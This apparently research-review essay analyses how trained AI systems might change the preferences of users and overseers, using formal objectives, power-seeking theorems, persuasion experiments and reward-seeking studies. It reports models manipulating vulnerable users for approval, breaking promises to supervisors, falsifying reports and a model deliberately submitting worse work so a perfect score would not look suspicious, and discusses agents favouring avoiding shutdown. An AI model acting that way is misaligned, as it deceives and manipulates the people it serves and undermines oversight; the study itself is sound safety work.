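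| Objective | Who rates each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as he is at that step | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person as he is at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial | The person as he was at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-shift | The person as he would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
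| Myopic | The person as he is now, for one step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Agreement of all selves | Every version of him that the system could bring about | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The real-time entry for Bob assumes at least three steps. The final objective favours converting him even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob rates his conversion at 100, compared with the 10 he would have given if left alone. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare responses after reading them. A model can do well by persuading the reader that its response is good, through flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out.

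An assistant that rates everything by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as in the poet example. Suppose the ambitious Derek rates each step of a poet's life at 10 (own illustration). Ten steps of encouragement then earn the assistant 100 under the initial objective. But Derek comes to dislike the life he has been encouraged to lead, and in the example he then rates it at −10 per step. The assistant can satisfy his initial preferences only by changing them, and his later dislike doesn't reduce its reward, so the result can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward.

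The initial objective can also keep a person in the attitude he started with. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the best policy is to keep him that way, and to convert him again if he changes his mind. Regularly updating the system's model of his preferences might not help, because the system could make sure before each update that he still wanted conspiracy theories.

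The natural-shift objective avoids this trap when people would have changed their minds without the system. But a tutor or a therapy chatbot may be useful because it helps people develop in ways they otherwise wouldn't, and this objective doesn't reward that. It doesn't help Derek either, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is acceptable if every reachable version of the person rates its total result at least as highly as the result of inaction. Among acceptable policies, the system picks one for which no alternative is rated higher by one version without being rated lower by another. Over H steps, the original Bob rates inaction at 10H and being shown conspiracy theories n times at 10H − 110n. A policy that shows them to him even once is therefore unacceptable, however much the converted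 Bob would enjoy it.

This rule allows some influence. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and a system can persuade Taylor to choose either. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think that remaining stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule allows the system to help. The rule doesn't determine which career the system should recommend, because the cook and the teacher disagree.

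More often, the rule permits nothing. In the office example, the manager rated a software move at −2 on Monday and +3 on Friday, so the rule forbids it because her Monday self would reject it. The rule also forbids the personal trainer's nudge to a tired client, which has the same rewards as Bob's case. The reachable selves may also include unreasonable ones. If the assistant could turn the manager into someone who hated every project, that possible manager could veto all of them (own illustration). Kanwal and Tran conclude from this line of work that robustness to changing preferences is trivial on its own. Designers also need a standard for judging preference changes, and they have to say whose preferences count.

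### Real-time approval as an ordinary reward

Carroll and colleagues point out that real-time reward can be written as an ordinary reward function if the state includes the person's current attitude:

R((s, θ), a) = R_θ(s, a)

Turner and colleagues' theorems attach rewards to states, not actions, so in Bob's case, each state also has to record what the system did (own illustration).

| State | Reward | Possible next states |
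|---|---|---|
| Original Bob, left alone | 10 | Original Bob, left alone or shown theories |
| Original Bob, shown theories | −100 | Converted Bob, left alone or shown theories |
| Converted Bob, left alone | −100 | Original Bob, left alone or shown theories |
| Converted Bob, shown theories | 100 | Converted Bob, left alone or shown theories |

The theorems now apply, but they show no tendency to convert Bob. Swapping the first state with the last, and the second with the third, leaves the dynamics unchanged. There are 12 distinct ways to assign the rewards 10, −100, −100 and 100 to the four states. An extremely patient agent does best by leaving Bob alone forever under five of them, by keeping him a conspiracy theorist forever under another five, and by switching him back and forth under the remaining two.

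Real-time approval is one of the five goals that favour keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist, because the converted Bob gives the highest rating, not because conversion gives the agent more options. A developer could discover this by examining that goal alone, even though most goals in its orbit don't favour permanent conversion.

In the office assistant example, by contrast, winning over the manager makes more projects available, so counting goals does show a tendency to influence her. If the assistant were also rewarded for her approval, it could have a second reason to influence her. Giving it a world-only goal instead might remove the second reason but would usually leave the first.

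### Leaving the person's attitude out of the calculation

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, which ignore any benefit that reaches the agent through a delicate state, address both reasons. To protect a person's attitude in this way, the designer picks a default action and estimates how the attitude would develop after it. When scoring any other action, the objective uses this estimated attitude, but takes the action's remaining effects as they are:

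score of a = utility if the agent does a, but the attitude develops as it would after the default action

Suppose the default in the earlier table of clicks is the apolitical post, which leaves the user calm. The political post then scores 0.4 and the apolitical post 0.5, so the recommender chooses the apolitical one.

In the causal graph, this cuts the arrows into the attitude from the agent's action and from the rest of the world. No path then runs from the action to the attitude, so by the test of Everitt and colleagues the agent cannot have a control incentive on it. The path still exists in the real environment, but training selects the policy that is best in the cut graph, so the cut graph determines what the agent has an incentive to control.

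Designers can estimate the default attitude by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, applying a rule for how such attitudes usually develop, or assuming it stays as it is now. Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks is an example of the last method. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have an incentive to change the attitude.

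If leaving the manager alone is the default in the five-project model, every plan is scored as if she permitted only project A, so no plan can earn more by winning her over. The share of world-only goals that strictly favour influence falls from 4/5 to zero, and the same is true of goals that depend on her attitude. But under all these goals, persuading her at the meeting now scores the same as leaving her alone, so the objective gives the assistant no reason to choose one over the other.

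Farquhar and colleagues illustrate what an agent does if the attitude changes anyway. Their agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as fixed, so it takes the long path and earns 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When they made one action in ten random, this agent sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

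An office assistant that kept the manager's current attitude fixed in its calculations would behave similarly. It wouldn't try to make her care more about costs, but if a chance remark made her do so, it would submit the project she had previously refused.

A system with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in the topics they saw. All three ways of estimating the default reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, and some occurred even when the recommendations were random. Accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly, which strengthens their existing tastes whether or not the system gains from it.

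Derek's case is more extreme. Suppose the assistant's encouragement leads him directly to write poetry, and he comes to dislike it as a result. If the objective holds his ambition fixed, the assistant has no control incentive on his attitude, because his later dislike doesn't affect the score. But the objective still rewards the encouragement that causes the dislike. The assistant therefore has no incentive to change his preferences under Everitt and colleagues' definition, but it does have one under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because every optimal policy changes them. The first definition is more useful for predicting whether the assistant would look for new ways to change Derek, and the second for predicting whether he will end up changed.

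The method is also hard to apply. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure the required effects without further assumptions, because the same action can't both have and not have its usual effect on a person. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulation, but they then need a good model of how people's attitudes develop.

They must also decide which parts of a person's attitude to protect. In the office example (own illustration), if they protect only the manager's priorities, the assistant can still gain by forging trial results to change her beliefs about the software. If they protect her beliefs as well, the assistant gains nothing from forging results, but it also gains nothing from showing her honest ones.

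## Do the results carry over to trained AI systems?

Causal tests start from a goal that somebody has written down. Developers of a trained system write down a reward function and choose a training method, but they have to find out afterwards what the resulting network pursues, if it pursues anything. The power-seeking theorems apply to such a network only if moving the reward from one outcome to another would also have redirected its behaviour.

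### What a learner never finds

Turner and Tadepalli study this condition in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result that most assignments of rewards to screens favour leaving the first room assumes a player who can search every course of play for the best screen. But a reward can affect a learner only after the learner comes across it. DQN, a reinforcement learning method from 2015, never gets out of the first room. It would stay there whatever rewards developers placed elsewhere, so no permutation of rewards can retarget it to another room.

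Other training methods explore better. Suppose one such method can reach three more rooms and find a sword there. The reward is a weighted count of the items the player holds at the end, with a different positive weight for each item. If the trained player stays in the first room for the key, the key must have a larger weight than the sword. If the two weights are swapped, the player goes for the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people are impressed partly by developers' ability to direct the same method at many different outcomes.

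An office assistant that learned by trial and error would also have to discover that it can influence the manager (own illustration). Suppose that in each training episode of the five-project model, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saying something that wins the manager over. Until then, it receives only the reward for project A. After that, it learns to repeat what it said whenever it prefers another project. The chance that it has made this discovery is 9.5 per cent after 1,000 episodes, 63 per cent after 10,000 and more than 99.9 per cent after 100,000.

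Winning her over is strictly better under 96 of the 120 rankings of the projects. But with fewer than about 6,900 episodes, the trained assistant is more likely to leave her alone under every one of them. With more episodes, it is more likely to win her over under all 96. The office and the goals are the same in both cases, so a tendency of optimal agents can be absent in a learner and then appear with longer training.

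A language model needs less luck to discover persuasion, because the text it learns from contains many examples of it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests how much such examples matter. Its models first learn from a corpus of games in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better, and then train by reinforcement learning on the outcome alone. In one setting, the switch made up 1 in 23 of the decisions in the corpus. Nine out of ten runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83 per cent of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key and did more harm than good.

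One result in that paper weakens the case that a lack of exploration might protect an overseer. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Whether the model discovered the switch at all during a run mattered much more than how often it tried the switch in a particular situation. An assistant that has learned to persuade reluctant customers might therefore do the same to its manager, even if it never tried this on an overseer during training.

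*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point from actions to motives. A reward can favour one motive over another only if both produce behaviour during training. If all the persuasion in a training run came from a wish to inform people, the reward could not strengthen a wish to manipulate them.

### Goals that fit the training

Even an agent that explores thoroughly may end up with a goal its developers didn't intend. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what such an agent will do in a situation unlike any it met in training. They assume the agent learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

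They illustrate this set with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the trained agent enters a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutdown leads to a terminal state that gives its reward once, unlike Off in the eight-state example, which gives its reward at every step. Carrying on lets the agent reach recurrent states, which it can visit repeatedly. The proof starts with a goal that makes shutdown optimal, then swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state.

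1. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits the agent can make to the recurrent state. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it exceeds 1 for a patient enough agent.
2. Shutdown was optimal before the swap, so its reward was at least V times the reward of the recurrent state.
3. After the swap, the recurrent state has the larger reward and the agent can collect it repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
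4. Neither state occurred in training, so the swap leaves every reward the agent received there unchanged.

With n suitable recurrent states, there are n such swaps. Each orbit within the compatible set then has at least n goals that favour avoiding shutdown for every goal that favours shutdown, a share of at least n/(n + 1). More states are suitable when the agent is more patient. Suppose the agent could reach a state d steps later than it could reach shutdown, and then stay there (own illustration). V is then γᵈ/(1 − γ), so the state is suitable if d is at most 21 when γ = 0.9, and at most 458 when γ = 0.99.

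Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and invite others to relax them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that it can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training. Negative rewards are excluded because an agent that received one in every state would do best to shut down and receive only one. Thorstad's criticism of the count would apply to the random choice of goal, since a developer's training may make some compatible goals much more likely than others.

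The fourth step also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states during training, a condition that isn't on their list. Otherwise, the swap might produce a goal outside the compatible set. Suppose that throughout training the agent could have opened a door to the new region but never did. A goal that puts a large, repeatable reward behind the door would have made opening it optimal, so that goal doesn't fit the agent's behaviour, even though it agrees with every reward the agent received.

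### The same swap with an overseer's attitude

An equivalent swap exists for the manager if everything about her is new to the assistant. Suppose developers train the assistant on old projects with another manager, in an office from which it cannot reach the new manager's, and then deploy it in the five-project model (own illustration). Swapping the reward of A with that of B, C, D or E changes nothing in training. The four swaps again give a share of 4/5, however patient the assistant is.

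The majority result no longer holds if the assistant carried out project A in training and learned a fixed reward for it. Permutations can then rearrange only the other four rewards, which never changes whether the best of the four beats A. Under a world-only goal, either every member of the orbit therefore strictly favours winning her over or none does. If A is worth r on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other rewards are independent and uniform on that scale, influence is strictly better with probability 1 − r⁴. This is 94 per cent for r = 0.5, 34 per cent for r = 0.9 and 4 per cent for r = 0.99. Training that makes a permitted outcome very attractive can therefore greatly reduce the probability that influence is strictly better.

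Training may also fail to determine whether the assistant has a goal about its overseer's mind. If no overseer changed her mind during training, "carry out A" and "carry out A and change the overseer's mind" may fit the data equally well, so the assistant could have learned either. If overseers did change their minds, their ratings could help separate the two goals. But overseers whom the assistant had won over might rate it more highly, and training would then wrongly favour the second goal.

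The condition about the unopened door also applies here. A chat assistant can try to persuade its overseer in any training conversation. If it valued changed minds, knew how to change them and expected no penalty, it would have tried, so its not trying is some evidence against such a goal. The evidence is weaker if the training overseers were automatic graders, which have no minds to change, or if the assistant hadn't yet learned how to persuade anyone. The swap argument is therefore strongest where deployment gives the assistant a kind of access to people that it didn't have in training.

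### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training gives an agent a goal. Turner has objected to treating the reward function as that goal since his 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. A network trained with a reward need not represent that reward or try to get more of it. Turner and Tadepalli accept this in a footnote, where they note that reward affects how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that it will keep pursuing reward outside the situations it trained in.

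One of Turner's examples is an AI that grabs trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models through such patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. An office assistant could acquire the pattern "when the manager hesitates, mention the budget", and training would strengthen it if it helped get plans approved. The assistant would then shift the manager's priorities without representing them or working out that changing them would open up more projects.

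The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, gives the size of such a change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models:

change in the average level of a trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that answer. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the answers that become more likely also show more of the trait.

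Suppose half of a model's answers are detailed and half are brief (own illustration). It flatters the user in 30 per cent of the detailed answers and 10 per cent of the brief ones, or 20 per cent overall. The reward depends only on detail, and one update makes each detailed answer 1.2 times as likely and each brief answer 0.8 times as likely. Flattery then rises to 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, or 22 per cent. It would have stayed at 20 per cent if it had been equally common in both kinds of answer.

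A simulation from the same paper keeps the rewards fixed and varies how a trait is distributed across answers. The model's reward improves in the same way each time, but the trait develops differently. A tendency to influence people can therefore spread when it gains the agent nothing, or fail to spread when it would gain the agent a lot. The original theorems don't describe either case, because they count the goals for which influence is optimal.

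Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem can still apply under this view, because it treats training as a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. If permuting the reward function changes the policy's outcomes in the required way, most reward functions in an orbit will train policies that reach the larger set of outcomes, whatever happens inside the network. But someone has to show that a given training method meets this condition. The exact fractions in the five-project model carry over only if training finds a nearly optimal policy for its reward function.

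### Can AI systems change people's attitudes?

An agent can learn to win over an overseer only if something it could say would change her mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved the ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

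| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at key moments of their earlier conversations, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed.

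Quantity of information seems to explain most of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that the persuader had lied. The office manager's assistant can therefore gain as much from forged trial results as from honest ones.

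In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, both compared with an unrelated chat.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

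The theorems predict particular actions only at irreversible forks. A change in attitude that mostly fades within a year is mostly reversible, but a decision made before it fades, such as the manager's approval of project C in the week when she is persuaded, can be irreversible.

The first three experiments measured opinions about policy, which depend on both what people want and what they believe. The importance of factual claims suggests that much of the change in opinion came from changes in belief, but the ratings can't distinguish these from changes in desire. In all four experiments, the AI argued because researchers had told it to. The results therefore show that AI systems can influence attitudes and decisions when instructed to, but provide no evidence about how many goals would lead a system to try this on its own.

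### Do trained models act on what their grader wants?

Experiments that train models on approval bear more directly on that question. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate them into giving positive feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the others.

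Such selective behaviour does not lower the model's ratings from the other 98 per cent of users, and it is hard to notice. If an auditor reads 20 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 67 per cent chance that none involves a vulnerable user (own illustration). The experiment measured one kind of decision, the rating given by the simulated user, and tested one trained behaviour under one kind of goal. It confirms that rewarding approval can produce influence in practice, as the analysis of approval-based objectives predicts, but it provides little evidence about world-only goals.

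The later paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether models learn a more general habit of working out what their grader rewards and doing that, which it calls reward-seeking. This habit is hard to observe in ordinary use, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader acts like one that tries to satisfy its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The experimenters therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and the developers.

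1. They took saved versions, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no safety training.
2. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
3. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
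4. They put both copies in a task where the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can finish the work only by using it.

The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, never how AI models behave, so the models had no example to imitate. They broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
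|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is close to a direct test of retargetability. The experimenters swapped two preferences and checked whether the model's choice changed with them. The late checkpoint's choice did change, and it was more likely to break the promise than keep it under one belief and more likely to keep it under the other. The early checkpoint was more likely to keep the promise under both. But the swap changed what the model believed about its grader, whereas the theorem about training concerns permutations of the reward function that produces the model. A single swap between two options also doesn't make either option a majority, which would require one side to have more outcomes than the other.

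The gap between the late and early checkpoints was similarly large in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. In these tests, the grader's preference conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, invented European laws. The models' tendency to side with the grader grew over training in each of these conflicts, while their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

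The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. A comparison between two checkpoints is therefore more reliable than the absolute figure for either.

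Models that had learned to cheat on tests shifted even further towards the grader's preferred style. Learning to cheat raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear, so the o3 result may depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning a model receives.

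Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes one such pressure, the variety of the training tasks. Reward-seeking, or guessing what the grader will reward, can help in every task, while a trick specific to one task earns reward only there. In the essay's toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however improbable it was at the start. The variety required grows roughly as a power of that initial improbability.

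The same argument would apply to influence only if overseers could be influenced in many of the training environments. Human raters give a model practice at changing minds, and other language models that act as judges might too, but a program that runs unit tests does not.

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs but not the grader, so their main result concerns the models' decisions. It shows one disposition growing within one training run, but doesn't show that models try to change what a grader wants. An approval-seeking model that can't change its grader's preferences may do as it is told. These models respond to the attitude state θ, which is necessary for some kinds of influence but is much weaker than wanting to control θ.

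The promise task does involve beliefs, however, because a model that promises not to use the tool and then uses it leaves the supervisor with a false belief about what it did. Højmark and colleagues also mention an incident that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported about a Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted worse work because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This behavior resembles the earlier model of a manager who reacts to what her assistant seems to want, where the assistant's first incentive was to manage her beliefs about itself.
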